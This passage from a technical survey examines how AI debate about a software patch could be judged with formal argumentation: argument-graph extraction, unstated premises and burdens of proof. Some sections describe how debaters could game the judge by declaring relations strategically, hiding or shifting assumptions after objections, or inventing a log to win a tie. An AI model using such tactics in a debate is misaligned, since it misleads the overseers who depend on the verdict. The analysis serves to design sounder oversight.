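The parliamentary study comes closer to the task of drawing arrows because it labels relations between pairs of statements, an approach called relation-based argument mining. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same label as the human coders for 74% of 481 pairs from European Parliament debates. The coders agreed with each other on only 76.6%, and their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.30 to 0.54. Since the coders disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs, some debates may have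 no single correct graph that a better model could extract.

Ambiguity doesn't explain most errors, though. Pietroń and colleagues had an annotator re-examine 442 statements about abortion where GPT-5.2's labels differed from the official ones. The annotator considered 46% of the statements borderline but still judged the model wrong on 80% of the 442.

Models could also debate which label is correct. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), Bąba and Chudziak had one model estimate how likely each label was for a pair of statements from a student essay. Two debaters then defended the two likeliest labels, and a stronger model picked the winner, or chose "no relation" if neither side had enough evidence. Debating all 2,407 pairs corrected 249 labels but made 236 correct ones wrong. Macro F1 was 0.561 after the debates, compared with 0.562 for the first model's guesses.

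Debate raised macro F1 to 0.585 when it was limited to the 14% of pairs where the first model was least confident. But that threshold was chosen after comparing results on the same test pairs, and the stronger model scored 0.578 without debate. The best F1 for attacks, the only relation in a Dung framework, was 0.427. That is a poor score, though the test set had only 42 attacks, so one or two pairs can change it noticeably.

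Training a model on labelled examples can help or hurt, depending on the model and the number of examples. RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller model, reached an F1 of only 0.167 for attacks after training on the essays, which contained 160 attacks. Bąba and Chudziak also cite Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025), who found that well-prompted language models outperformed RoBERTa at relation-based mining. By contrast, *The Argument is the Explanation* cites an F1 of 0.747 for a trained Llama 3 70B that linked and labelled statements in medical abstracts.

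The patch debate contains what argumentation theorists call an undercut, an attack on the step from a premise to a conclusion, which is especially easy to miss. A debater who makes argument b, that the calling code limits the input length, can accept that the patch removes a bounds check and still deny that the removal makes the patch unsafe. Pirozelli and colleagues give the example of someone who infers from a wet lawn that it rained. Someone who replies that the sprinkler ran overnight accepts that the lawn is wet but rejects the inference. A model that looks for contradictions between a and b may find none, because the conflict depends on a premise that neither debater stated. Annotators rated the system's handling of undercuts highly, but only eight of the textbook arguments contained any.

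### How a wrong arrow changes the verdict

The effect of a missing arrow depends on its position and on the rule. The table shows the effect of deleting one attack at a time from the full patch debate, with all base scores at 0.5.

| Missing attack | r under grounded semantics | Strength of r under DF-QuAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accepted | 0.344 |
| d → c | Rejected | 0.313 |
| c → b | Accepted | 0.375 |
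| b → a | Rejected | 0.250 |
| a → r | Accepted | 0.500 |

The grounded verdict flips only when the system misses either of the defender's two replies. Missing one of the critic's attacks changes nothing, because the defender had already answered it. Under DF-QuAD, every deletion changes the strength of r, but deletions farther from the claim change it less. Losing d → c lowers the strength of r by about 0.03, while losing a → r raises it by about 0.16. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the DF-QuAD verdict changes only when a → r is missing, a deletion that does not affect the grounded verdict.

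Under DF-QuAD, labelling an attack as a support causes a larger error than missing the attack. With these base scores, it changes r's strength by exactly twice as much. For example, if the system labels a as supporting r, r's strength rises to 0.656. Grounded semantics has no support relation, so there the mistake has the same effect as missing the attack.

Suppose a system finds each of the four attacks with probability p, independently of the others, and adds no false ones. Grounded semantics accepts r if a → r is missing, if the first two attacks from the claim are present but c → b is missing, or if all four are present. The probability of the right verdict is therefore

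$$P(\text{r accepted}) = (1-p) + p^2(1-p) + p^4$$

With p at 0.8, the verdict is right 74% of the time, although the system recovers the whole graph only 41% of the time. So in about a third of runs, the verdict is right even though the graph is wrong. If the debate had ended before d, so that the critic should win, the verdict would be right 67% of the time.

False attacks can be just as harmful. If arguments can attack only earlier ones, six false attacks are possible in the patch debate. Three of them (b on r, d on r, and d on b) would reverse the grounded verdict, and each would show the defender attacking their own side.

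Extraction systems do report attacks between arguments by the same speaker. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026), these made up 17.75% of the attacks that a model reported when simply asked for them. A method that also used the probabilities the model assigned to each label cut this to 7.17%. If a designer forbade such attacks, no single false attack would reverse the grounded verdict in the patch debate, but the graph could no longer show a debater contradicting themselves.

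### Checking the graph before using it

Developers often ask another language model to review a graph. Bąba and Chudziak tested this in a second paper, *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026). They used human-annotated argument graphs of 112 short texts, with three to ten nodes per graph. They made 404 defective copies of these graphs by removing a required field, duplicating an identifier, pointing a link at something that didn't exist, or creating a loop of supports. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed every graph three times.

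The reviewer flagged every duplicate identifier and every broken link, 97% of the loops, and 96% of the missing fields in at least one run. But it also objected to the structure of 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%), and it gave different verdicts in identical runs on 6.2% of the correct graphs. It objected more often when a correct graph contained an exception, the format's way of recording an undercut, because it sometimes treated a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it. An ordinary program can check for all four defects without these errors, in about a millisecond instead of nearly three seconds.

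Bąba and Chudziak therefore propose checking graphs in layers, with the cheapest and most reliable checks first:

1. A program checks the format and looks for duplicate identifiers, broken links, disconnected items, loops, and statements that don't appear in the source text.
2. A solver translates the graph into a Dung framework and applies grounded semantics. It blocks a graph that it cannot evaluate and flags one whose main claim doesn't survive.
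3. A language model judges whether the graph fits the meaning of the text.
4. Models debate the cases where the system is unsure.
5. A person decides whatever remains.

The experiment compared the first layer with a model reviewer on structural defects. It did not test the solver, the rule for starting a debate, or a model's ability to tell whether a graph fits its text, and nobody ran the layers together.

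That leaves out the errors that matter most for a verdict, because a graph with a wrong arrow can still be well formed. A program could catch any of the four deletions in the patch debate by checking that every argument has a path to the claim, since removing an arrow from a chain cuts it in two. But it couldn't determine where the missing arrow belongs or detect an arrow with the wrong label.

The solver's rule for flagging possible extraction errors would also need to change for debates. An essay writer presumably wants the main claim to survive, so its defeat suggests an extraction error. In a debate, the main claim should be defeated if the critic has the better case. Flagging only defeated claims would therefore send the critic's wins for review but not the defender's.

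### Letting debaters declare their own links

Debaters could spare the system much of this work by saying which earlier statement each new one answers and whether it attacks or supports it. In the patch debate, four declarations would replace the ten pairwise judgements that remain even when arguments can bear only on earlier ones. ArgLLM already gets its attacks and supports in a similar way, but Bąba and Chudziak point out that it doesn't check whether an argument really has the requested relation.

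Debaters can also exploit their choice of what to declare. If the patch debate stops after b, the defender wins under DF-QuAD by declaring b a support for r instead of an attack on a. Both descriptions are reasonable, so a defender who knows the rule will declare a support. A less honest debater could declare an attack where none exists.

Someone would still have to check the declarations, but judging one proposed arrow is easier than searching for it among all the pairs. Misra and colleagues provide some evidence that models can do this. They used debates from the website iDebate, where human authors pair each point with a counterpoint. Six models scored these declared attacks at 0.756 out of 1 on average, much higher than other arguments against the same points. But the counterpoints were genuine attempts at rebuttal, so the result doesn't show how well models would spot a false declaration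 made to win a debate.

Even a correctly extracted attack may be a bad argument, and judging that is a separate task.

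## Unstated premises in debate arguments

Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion an enthymeme. Most everyday arguments are enthymemes. Someone who says "take an umbrella, the forecast is for rain" doesn't add that umbrellas keep people dry, because everyone knows it.

Such gaps can determine the computed verdict, because objections often target a premise the other side never stated. In the patch debate, argument b is "the code that calls this function limits the input length", and the reply, c, is that a second caller sets no limit. Both can be true, and they conflict only if b includes the unstated premise that the function has no other caller. Whether the graph should contain an arrow from c to b therefore depends on how someone completes b.

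The later arguments also have unstated premises. Argument c is an objection only if long input can reach the second caller. Argument d, that the production configuration disables that caller, depends on the premise that nobody will run the patch anywhere else.

### One argument, two verdicts

Argument b's unstated premise has at least two natural readings. The defender may mean that no other code calls the function, or that no other code passes it outside input and the program's own data is always short. A second caller without a limit refutes the claim about callers but not the claim about outside input.

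| | b assumes no other caller | b assumes no other source of outside input |
|---|---|---|
| Does c attack b? | Yes | No |
| r under grounded semantics, debate ends after c | Rejected | Accepted |
| r under DF-QuAD, debate ends after c | 0.313 | 0.375 |
| r under grounded semantics, full debate | Accepted | Accepted |

If the debate ends after c, the grounded verdict depends on a premise that nobody wrote. DF-QuAD is less sensitive, since the choice changes r by about 0.06 and r stays below the usual cut-off either way. A designer could also record the doubt as a weight on the arrow, as Qnt-Arg does. A weight of 0.5 would put r at 0.344, halfway between the two values. In the full debate, the missing premise no longer affects the grounded verdict, because d answers c.

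An unstated premise is harder to notice when it is that two words, such as "dad" and "father", mean the same thing. *Understanding Enthymemes in Deductive Argumentation Using Semantic Distance Measures* (Hunter, 2022) models this case. In the patch debate, the caller might limit input to 200 characters while the block of memory holds 200 bytes. A character can take up to four bytes in the common UTF-8 encoding, so b could be true and the function could still write past the end of the block.

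### Real arguments as approximations

To treat unstated premises logically, *Real Arguments are Approximate Arguments* (Hunter, 2007) first defines a complete argument as a pair ⟨Φ, α⟩, where α is the claim and Φ is a consistent set of premises that entails α, with no unnecessary premises. An approximate argument is also a pair of premises and a claim, but it need not meet these requirements. An enthymeme is an approximate argument that has only some of the premises of a complete one, too few to entail the claim.

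Write *limit* for "the calling code limits the input length", *only* for "no other code calls the function", and *short* for "every input to the function is short enough". The defender's complete argument is then

$$\langle \{\text{limit},\ \text{only},\ \text{limit} \wedge \text{only} \rightarrow \text{short}\},\ \text{short} \rangle$$

In Hunter's model, each participant privately estimates, from 0 to 1, how much each statement is common knowledge between them. The speaker drops every premise whose estimate is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7, and the defender estimates 0.3 for *limit*, 0.9 for *only* and 1 for the rule connecting them to *short*. The defender then sends only ⟨{limit}, short⟩.

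The listener adds premises until the claim follows, preferring those that seem most widely known. A listener who rates how widely known *only* is at 0.4, but rates "no other source of outside input" at 0.8 and its connecting rule at 1, will reconstruct an argument that the defender never made. Hunter proves that if both sides have identical, all-or-nothing views of what is common knowledge, the intended argument is among the possible completions, though there may be others. The listener is certain to recover the intended argument only if the defender leaves nothing out.

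Hunter also measures how much a completion differs from the intended argument:

$$E(X,Y) = \frac{|M(X \cup Y)|}{|M(X)|}$$

M(X) is the set of ways to assign true or false to the basic statements so that everything in X is true. Suppose a listener completes b with "if limit, then short" without considering other callers. The listener's premises allow two assignments, because *only* can be true or false, while the intended premises allow one. Taking the listener's premises as X and the intended ones as Y gives a score of 1/2, which Hunter calls the completion's adequacy. The listener's completion omits the premise that c attacks. In a debate, nobody could calculate this score without knowing the intended argument.

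Leaving out premises doesn't have to change a verdict. Hunter proves that a tree of shortened arguments gets the same verdict as the tree of complete ones, but in that proof a single speaker supplies both the arguments and the attacks between them. In a debate, the critic fills in the missing premises of the argument under attack, and whoever extracts the argument graph then fills in the missing premises of both that argument and the critic's again.

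Arguments can also leave out part of their conclusion. For example, b leaves readers to infer that the missing bounds check does no harm. According to *Using Enthymemes to Fill the Gap between Logical Argumentation and Revision* (2016), such partial claims can lead a listener to identify the wrong attacks between arguments.

Later research repairs enthymemes within a dialogue or a larger graph. In *Using Enthymemes in an Inquiry Dialogue System* (Black and Hunter, 2008), an agent that doesn't understand an enthymeme can query the other agent, and both can update what they believe they have in common. *An Axiomatic Study of a Modular Evaluation of Enthymeme Decoding* (Ben-Naim, David and Hunter, 2025) lets a completion remove irrelevant premises as well as add missing ones. *A Logic-based Framework for Decoding Enthymemes in Argument Maps* (David and Hunter, 2025) completes all the arguments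 in a map together.

Using the surrounding graph to infer unstated premises makes sense when everyone is cooperating. If c attacks b, then b presumably depends on the premise that there was no other caller. In a debate, though, the same inference lets the critic choose the defender's premise by choosing what to attack.

### How well people and models fill gaps

People often disagree about whether an argument has a gap. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had at least three trained annotators independently check each of 1,482 tweets about covid and immigration for enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Their agreement on whether something was missing, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.516 overall and ranged from 0.324 to 0.759 between batches. Much of that variation was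 due to differences between annotators. A model trained on the annotations reached an F1 of 0.610 for finding enthymemes in 149 new tweets. Debate speeches may be easier, since tweets are short and often sarcastic.

It is easier to test whether a model can choose between two given premises. The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT) provides a claim, a reason and two candidate premises, only one of which makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that young people's votes matter and the reason is that all votes matter. The candidates are that many young people vote and that many don't.

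Two groups tested different methods on the same 444 questions. In *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid*, Ku, Shin and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answer alone, then had two copies of it debate for up to ten rounds. In *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty*, Feng and Bikakis (2026) translated the text into logical formulas and picked the premise that conflicted less with the claim and supported it more. They also ran a natural language inference model directly on the text.

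| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Logical formulas (Feng and Bikakis) | 50.9% |
| Inference model, no formulas (Feng and Bikakis) | 70.0% |
| Two copies of GPT-4o mini, premises assigned (Ku and colleagues) | 69.8–72.1% |
| GPT-4o mini alone (Ku and colleagues) | 79.3% |
| Two copies of GPT-4o mini, free choice of premise (Ku and colleagues) | 84.5–86.9% |

The logical method records every step, but it barely beat guessing on this task. The plain inference model did better, both here and on the four other tasks that Feng and Bikakis tried. For now, designers who want a reconstruction they can inspect have to give up a lot of accuracy.

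Debate helped when the copies could choose their own premise. In the better of the two free-choice set-ups, it corrected 49 of the single model's errors and introduced 15. Assigning each copy a premise to defend made the results worse than having no debate. This is a concern for AI debate, which often assigns sides. But no judge took part, and Ku and colleagues marked a question wrong if the copies hadn't agreed after ten rounds. A judge might have picked the right premise in some of those debates.

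*ArgBench* (2026), a benchmark of 46 argumentation tasks, found that larger models tend to reason better about arguments, so current models would probably score higher than GPT-4o mini.

When a model writes the missing premise, another problem is that the speaker may not have had it in mind. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, asked DeepSeek v3.2 for two chains of reasoning from the same premise, one ending at the claim and the other at its opposite or at something neutral. They translated the chains into logic and had a solver check whether the claim followed. On 250 ARCT items where it should have followed, the solver confirmed that it did in 27.6% of cases with the stated premise alone and 56.0% with three generated steps. The added steps help, but because the model can write steps toward a claim or away from it, they are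 little evidence of what the speaker had in mind.

The same researchers applied a similar method to attacks and supports in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026). This time they told the model whether one statement supported or attacked another and asked for the steps in between. The solver then had to infer the relation from those steps. On 420 pairs, a third of them unrelated, its best accuracy was 42.6% without added steps and 55.5% with four. In a debate, nobody could tell the model the relation in advance, because the relation is what the graph is supposed to record.

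### Whose completion should count?

The most popular rule is charity, which means making the smallest change that turns the argument into a good one. *Enthymemes* (Paglieri and Woods, 2010) calls this the received view and rejects it in principle. In a debate, charity also rewards vagueness. A charitable judge would add the premise about outside input to b even if the defender had never thought of it, in effect arguing the defender's case. Nor does charity determine a single completion. "No other code calls the function" would make b conclusive but is false, while "most calls come from this code" may be true but doesn't cover the remaining calls.

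Another option is to add only the weakest premise that makes the claim follow. In classical logic, this is the bare conditional "if limit, then short", because for any added premise x,

$$\{\text{limit}, x\} \vdash \text{short} \iff x \vdash (\text{limit} \rightarrow \text{short})$$

Every premise that completes the argument therefore implies the conditional, so an objection that refutes the conditional refutes all the completions. To refute it, the critic must show that overlong input can reach the function even though the calling code sets a limit. The critic could do this by showing that a second caller accepts long input from users, not merely that a second caller exists.

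Adding an unstated premise of the form "if the stated premise is true, so is the conclusion" protects the defender from straw men, but also protects bad arguments. Pastor and Oostdijk recall an old objection that adding such a conditional makes any argument valid. For example, "The patch was written on a Tuesday, so it is safe" becomes valid once someone adds "if it was written on a Tuesday, it is safe". They therefore require annotators to identify a recognised pattern of reasoning behind each completed argument, such as an argument from authority or from cause to effect.

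Both rules assume that the argument has a missing premise. Hitchcock, in *Does the Traditional Treatment of Enthymemes Rest on a Mistake?*, doubts that people leave out premises as often as is traditionally supposed. If he is right, the defender may have gone straight from the limit to the conclusion without considering other callers, in which case any premise the judge adds is the judge's own invention.

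### Vagueness and clarification rounds

A debater can exploit the gap by waiting until the critic has replied to say what an argument assumes. Suppose the defender makes argument b and the critic replies by pointing to the second caller. If the defender then says that b was only ever about outside input, the critic has spent a turn attacking a premise that the defender now denies relying on. In the 2018 version of AI debate, a debater who changes its answer from Bali to Hawaii loses, but that rule doesn't cover changes to the assumptions behind an answer.

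Vagueness can also hide a premise that would look bad if stated plainly. Pastor and Oostdijk give the example of someone who refuses the COVID vaccine because they hope to have children, an argument that depends on the false premise that vaccines cause infertility. A graph of only the stated words would contain no false claim to attack. They also cite a study of Italian campaign slogans from 2006, in which voters mostly left contestable claims unchallenged when the slogans only implied them. Pilot versions that stated the same claims openly met immediate resistance.

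The opponent can also exploit an unstated premise. A critic might write, "The defender assumes that nobody will ever add another caller, which is absurd." If the system accepts this as the missing premise, b is defeated by an objection to something the defender never said. A neutral judge can misrepresent the argument by accident, since anyone who fills in a missing premise may produce a weaker argument than the speaker intended.

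The obvious remedy is a clarification round, in which the critic or the judge would ask the speaker what b assumes about other callers, and the answer would become part of b. Black and Hunter's agents can ask such questions, but they are working on a problem together, whereas a debater will give whichever answer helps its own side most. Even a self-serving answer is useful, though. "There are no other callers" gives the critic a specific claim to attack, and someone can check in the code whether "no other caller handles outside input" is true.

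When a defender is asked about an unstated premise, the timing of the answer matters more than its sincerity. If the defender is asked after seeing an objection c, it can pick an answer that avoids c. The defender therefore has to commit to an answer before seeing c, and the rules have to prevent it from changing that answer later.

Clarification can't remove every gap, because the answers also leave premises unstated. For instance, "There are no other callers" assumes that the search included plug-ins. A critic could also keep asking questions to use up the defender's turns. As a compromise, debaters could privately file their assumptions with each argument. The system would compute the verdict under each plausible way of filling the gaps and open the file only if the verdicts differed. The critic could then reply again if the original objection had attacked an assumption the defender didn't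 make. In the patch debate, the system would need to open the file if the debate ended after c, but not if it ended after d under grounded semantics.

A model would still have to list the plausible completions, and any completion it left out would never trigger a check. *GroundWork* (2026) similarly argues that people still need to inspect and correct what models produce when they reconstruct arguments in general. If a debater files nothing or refuses to answer, the rules must also settle which side has to supply the missing premise.

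## Burden of proof and arguments left unanswered

In a Dung framework, a debater who doesn't answer an argument concedes it, because grounded semantics accepts every argument that nobody attacks, even a bare assertion. If the defender says only that the patch is safe and the critic doesn't object, r is accepted without any supporting reason and the critic loses.

Dung built his theory around an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". In his example, two people whose countries are at war argue about which government is blocking negotiations. The first says that the other's government doesn't recognise hers. The second replies that hers doesn't recognise his either. These arguments attack each other, so grounded semantics accepts neither. The first then says that his government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If he doesn't reply, grounded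 semantics accepts both of her arguments, although she has offered no evidence for the accusation.

Argument d has the same effect in the patch debate. The critic wins if the limit is four statements and the defender wins if it is five, though the patch is the same.

### Why nobody answered

An opponent may leave an argument unanswered because the argument is right, because it seems irrelevant, or because no turns are left. The graph is the same in all three cases. If the critic checked the production configuration and found the second caller disabled, silence about d is a concession, and the default gives the right result. But if the critic had no turns left, the silence is not evidence for d. An irrelevant argument does no harm as long as the graph has no arrow from it to an argument that affects the outcome. If the graph includes such an arrow by mistake, the irrelevant argument can win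 the debate for the side that made it, because the opponent reasonably ignored it.

A side that had no chance to answer an objection can look as if it conceded. *Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) describes a memory system for AI agents in which three copies of a language model interpret the same business records from different points of view and object to one another's interpretations. The system then uses grounded semantics to choose among the interpretations. In response to a question about the risk from one client, the copy responsible for risk management objected to the other two and won. The explanation given to the user included the sentence "Neither perspective counterattacked." But the system runs only one round of criticism, in which the copies respond to each other's proposals and not to each other's objections, so the losing copies had no turn in which to answer.

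Courts can treat silence as agreement because the other party has had a chance to speak. In Dutch and Italian civil cases, a judge must accept a factual claim that the other party doesn't contest, even without evidence for it. Prakken and Sartor call this the burden of contesting in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*. In an AI debate, the opponent has no chance to answer the closing statement.

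Competitive debaters call an unanswered argument "dropped". Many judges treat a dropped argument as true for the rest of the round, whatever they believe, while others ask whether it mattered. A contributor to Ethos Debate, a coaching site, recalls losing a round 2–1 even though the opponent had dropped several direct responses. Each had taken about fifteen seconds, and the judges found them too brief to sway the round. Grounded semantics can't discount an argument in this way. A gradual semantics can, if the argument has a low base score, but the result depends on whoever assigns the scores.

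A ban on new arguments in the last turn would help only partly. If the ban covered d, c would go unanswered and the critic would win. If the ban allowed replies to earlier points, d would still go unanswered.

Another remedy is to let earlier statements count against later ones. Misra and colleagues do this in GRASP by scoring attacks in both directions. If the critic had said at the start that the production settings change every week, that remark could weaken d without another turn. This is impossible in systems where arguments can attack only earlier ones.

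The last word may matter less to human judges. In the detective-story experiment, Liu and colleagues found a larger advantage for the first speaker in debates they had not rewritten. The 72 judges of those debates were right 75% of the time when the true side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second, though differences between the four stories could again explain some of the gap. *When Order Matters* (2026) found a first-speaker advantage in discussions where models speak in turn and then settle on the majority's answer. When a strong model spoke before two weaker ones rather than after them, it had more influence and the group was more accurate. Judging a single chain of replies by grounded semantics would remove any such advantage and always favor the last speaker.

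### Production, persuasion and tactics

Lawyers have rules for what happens when a party says too little. Prakken and Sartor distinguish three burdens that people often run together:

- The *burden of production* is the duty to offer some evidence on an issue. A party that offers none loses the issue at once.
- The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the judge, to a required degree, by the end of the case. If the judge is still in doubt, the party with this burden loses.
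- The *tactical burden* falls on whichever party would probably lose if the case ended now. No law assigns it.

Their example is a murder trial. The prosecution has to produce evidence of a killing and of intent. It doesn't have to anticipate every defence, so the accused has to produce some evidence of self-defence, such as a witness who says the victim had a knife. The prosecution then has to persuade the court that the killing was not self-defence. It calls a witness who says the accused had time to run away, and the defence replies that this witness was a friend of the victim. The tactical burden shifts with each step, while the other two burdens stay with the side the law assigned them to.

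Prakken and Sartor call an argument justified if it survives all its conflicts, overruled if a justified argument defeats it, and defensible if the conflict remains unresolved. To meet the burden of persuasion, a party must end with a justified argument for its claim; a defensible one isn't enough.

In the patch debate, the tactical burden passes to the other side after every objection or reply, and under grounded semantics, whichever side holds it when the turns run out loses. The defender has no burden of production for r, since r is accepted if the critic says nothing. That would be a strange rule for software, because a patch that nobody had tested or examined would pass.

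### Proof standards in Carneades

*The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) separates a claim from the arguments for and against it. A claim with no argument in its favour fails, so if an AI system asserted "the patch is safe" without supporting it, the claim would fail even if the opponent said nothing.

In the model, the type of premise also determines which side has to address it. An *ordinary premise* needs support even if the opponent is silent. An *assumption* holds until the opponent questions it, and then needs support. An *exception* blocks the argument only if there is a good enough case that it applies, and the opponent normally has to make that case.

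These types offer one way to handle argument b's unstated premise that no other code calls the function. If the premise is an assumption, the critic only has to ask whether there are other callers, and the defender must then show that there are none. If "another caller exists" is an exception, the critic has to find one. Gordon and colleagues prefer to give the burden of production to the party with better access to the evidence. For expert testimony, they treat unreliability as an exception because showing one case of unreliable behaviour is easier than proving there are none. The same reasoning favours asking the critic to find a caller.

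An argument counts in Carneades only if all its premises hold. Gordon and colleagues define three proof standards, which are rules for how much better one side must do before its claim succeeds:

- *Scintilla of evidence*: at least one argument for the claim counts.
- *Best argument*: some argument for the claim counts and has priority over every argument against it that counts.
- *Dialectical validity*: at least one argument for the claim counts, and no argument against it does.

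Suppose the defender of the patch adds the week of stress tests as an argument for safety. The missing bounds check is an argument against safety, except when every input is short enough. Arguments b, c and d are about whether that exception applies, and both sides accept the facts in them.

| Standard for "the patch is safe" | Debate ends after c | Full debate |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | Passes | Passes |
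| Best argument, tests have priority | Passes | Passes |
| Best argument, neither has priority | Fails | Passes |
| Dialectical validity | Fails | Passes |

After c, the tests and the missing check both count, so the result depends on the standard. After d, only the tests count. Without the tests, the claim would fail every standard even after d, because answering an objection isn't an argument for safety. Grounded semantics accepts r in that situation.

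The scintilla standard isn't enough to decide a winner, because after c, "the patch is unsafe" meets it too. It works better as a test of whether an issue deserves a hearing, which is how Gordon and colleagues use it in their version of the murder trial. Once the accused has produced evidence of self-defence, they change the standard so that self-defence stands unless the argument against it has priority. In a civil case, the defendant would have to prove self-defence, so it would fail if the arguments were equally strong. They mention O.J. Simpson, who won his criminal trial and lost a later civil case about the same killings.

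Later versions of Carneades give arguments numerical weights. "Clear and convincing evidence", for instance, requires an argument for the claim that exceeds a minimum weight and outweighs the best opposing argument by a set margin. Prakken and Sartor, in *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation*, object that Carneades assigns standards of proof to statements without settling which party has the burden. In their example of a criminal case, the user first enters self-defence as an exception, then partway through has to replace it with an ordinary premise that there was no self-defence. An automated debate would need a rule for when to make that change.

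### When neither side wins

Suppose the critic answers d with a new argument, e, that last night's log shows the second caller running. The configuration file and the log contradict each other, so d and e attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty, and one disputed fact has left all six arguments undecided. Preferred semantics returns two sets, {r, b, d} and {a, c, e}, which are the two sides of the debate, so something other than the semantics has to decide the winner.

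One rule is that the claimant loses an unclear debate, so the patch is rejected because the defender has not shown that it is safe. The opposite rule is that the challenger loses, so the patch is approved unless the critic defeats it. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* used a rule of this kind when it gave unclear debates to the defending side. Neither rule works for a question such as "Alaska or Bali?", where both debaters make the same kind of claim.

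The burden can also apply to a single disputed fact. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020) first applies grounded semantics, then revisits only the arguments left undecided. An argument with the burden of persuasion fails unless it beats the arguments against it and its own earlier steps are not in doubt. A failed argument can no longer defeat others.

They apply this to two legal cases in which grounded semantics leaves every disputed argument undecided. In one, it is unclear whether a doctor followed the medical guidelines. The doctor has the burden of proving that there was no negligence, so the doctor is liable. In the other, a woman has shot a robber in her house, and the evidence conflicts on whether he was threatening her with a gun. The prosecution has the burden of disproving self-defence, so the court acquits her. In the patch debate, if the defender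 had the burden of showing that the second caller is disabled, d would be defeated and r would fall. If the critic had the burden of showing that it is running, e would be defeated and r would stand.

Prakken and Sartor also distinguish two results of failing to meet a burden. Usually the claim remains unproved, but under what they call an inverted burden, as in the doctor's case, the opposite claim counts as established. If a patch wasn't proved safe, nobody would install it under either rule. But only an inverted burden would establish that the patch was unsafe, and that finding could serve as a premise in a later debate, for example about withdrawing other patches from the same system.

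Preferences can also break the tie. If logs generally outrank configuration files, e defeats d and the critic wins. Prakken and Sartor let the proof standard set how large the difference in strength must be for one argument to defeat another. If the margin for "beyond reasonable doubt" is 0.8, an argument of weight 0.95 that has the burden of proof defeats one of weight 0.05. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the two arguments defeat each other and the issue remains undecided. A strict standard therefore leaves more ties for another rule to resolve.

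A system can also give no verdict. When Sadowski and Chudziak asked how to prepare for a client's quarterly review, each of the three copies attacked the other two, and the grounded extension was empty. The system presented all three recommendations and the reasons for the conflict. That may help someone planning a meeting, but the copies were not trying to win. Sadowski and Chudziak prompted them to attack only when they had a genuine reason, and warn that a copy that attacked everything would reduce the system to trivial conflict.

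In a zero-sum debate, the choice of rule also affects which side gains by contradicting its opponent without good evidence.

| Rule for ties | Result for the patch | Who gains from a bare contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant loses | Fails | The critic |
| The challenger loses | Passes | The defender |
| Preferences decide | Depends on how the log and the file rank | Whoever can make a false source look reliable |
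| No verdict | None | Whoever was about to lose |

If claimants lose ties, a critic who can't refute d can win by inventing a log that contradicts it. Somebody has to check the log, or at least require the critic to produce it.

### The burden in a 0.5 cut-off

Gradual semantics avoids most visible ties, because two numbers are rarely equal, but it still assigns a burden. Prakken and Sartor note that when a method produces a number, the side with the burden of persuasion must get that number above the proof standard by the end. With DF-QuAD, the cut-off is the proof standard, and the side defending the claim has the burden.

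In the full patch debate, r ends at 0.344, below the usual cut-off of 0.5, although the defender has answered every objection. A single unanswered objection with a strength of only 0.02 is enough to make the patch fail, because it lowers r from a neutral base score of 0.5 to 0.49.

Changing the cut-off shifts the burden of proof without changing any argument. In the results below, which cover every stage of the original patch debate, a claim is accepted if its strength is at least the cut-off.

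| Cut-off | Winner |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | The defender, at every stage |
| One third | Whoever spoke last |
| 0.5 | The critic, from its first objection onwards |

With a threshold of one third, DF-QuAD gives the same verdict as grounded semantics at each stage, because the strength of r alternates between values above and below one third. If a designer instead picks 0.5 because it looks neutral, the defender can't win this debate by rebuttal alone.

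The cut-off also resolves the conflict between the configuration file and the log. With base scores of 0.5, repeated calculation gives d and e a score of one third each, and c, b, a and r then also score one third. Grounded semantics leaves all six arguments undecided, but the 0.5 cut-off rejects the patch, even though nobody has openly adopted a rule that claimants lose ties.

Rephrasing the claim doesn't remove the burden. If the root of the graph is "the patch is unsafe" and argument a supports it, the root's final score is 0.656 and the critic still wins. Wording matters only when support and attack balance exactly. Then "safe" and "unsafe" would each score 0.5 and pass, so the side whose claim the operator had put at the root would win. Raising the base score of "the patch is safe" does shift the burden, because it acts as a presumption of safety.

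### Who should have to prove that an output is safe

The costs of the two possible mistakes give one reason to put the burden on the side claiming safety. Let $C_u$ be the cost of approving an unsafe output and $C_s$ the cost of rejecting a safe one. If p is the probability that the output is safe, approving it has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C_u}{C_u + C_s}$$

If accepting an unsafe patch would do nine times as much damage as rejecting a safe one, the operator should accept a patch only when the probability that it is safe is above 90%. A strength of 0.9 under DF-QuAD doesn't show that this threshold is met, because argument strengths are not probabilities. Comparing the damage from the two errors still justifies a stricter standard for dangerous outputs and a looser one where mistakes do little damage and are easy to reverse.

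Burdens of proof are also commonly assigned to the side with better access to the evidence. This supports making a developer prove safety to a regulator, much as Italian law makes the doctor prove that there was no negligence. This reason applies less to a debate between two copies of one model, which may have the same information.

A heavy burden on the defender can also make the verdicts useless. A defender often can't prove in a few short statements that no input can crash a program, so a critic could defeat almost any patch by saying that some unknown input might cause a crash. The operator would then reject safe and unsafe patches alike.

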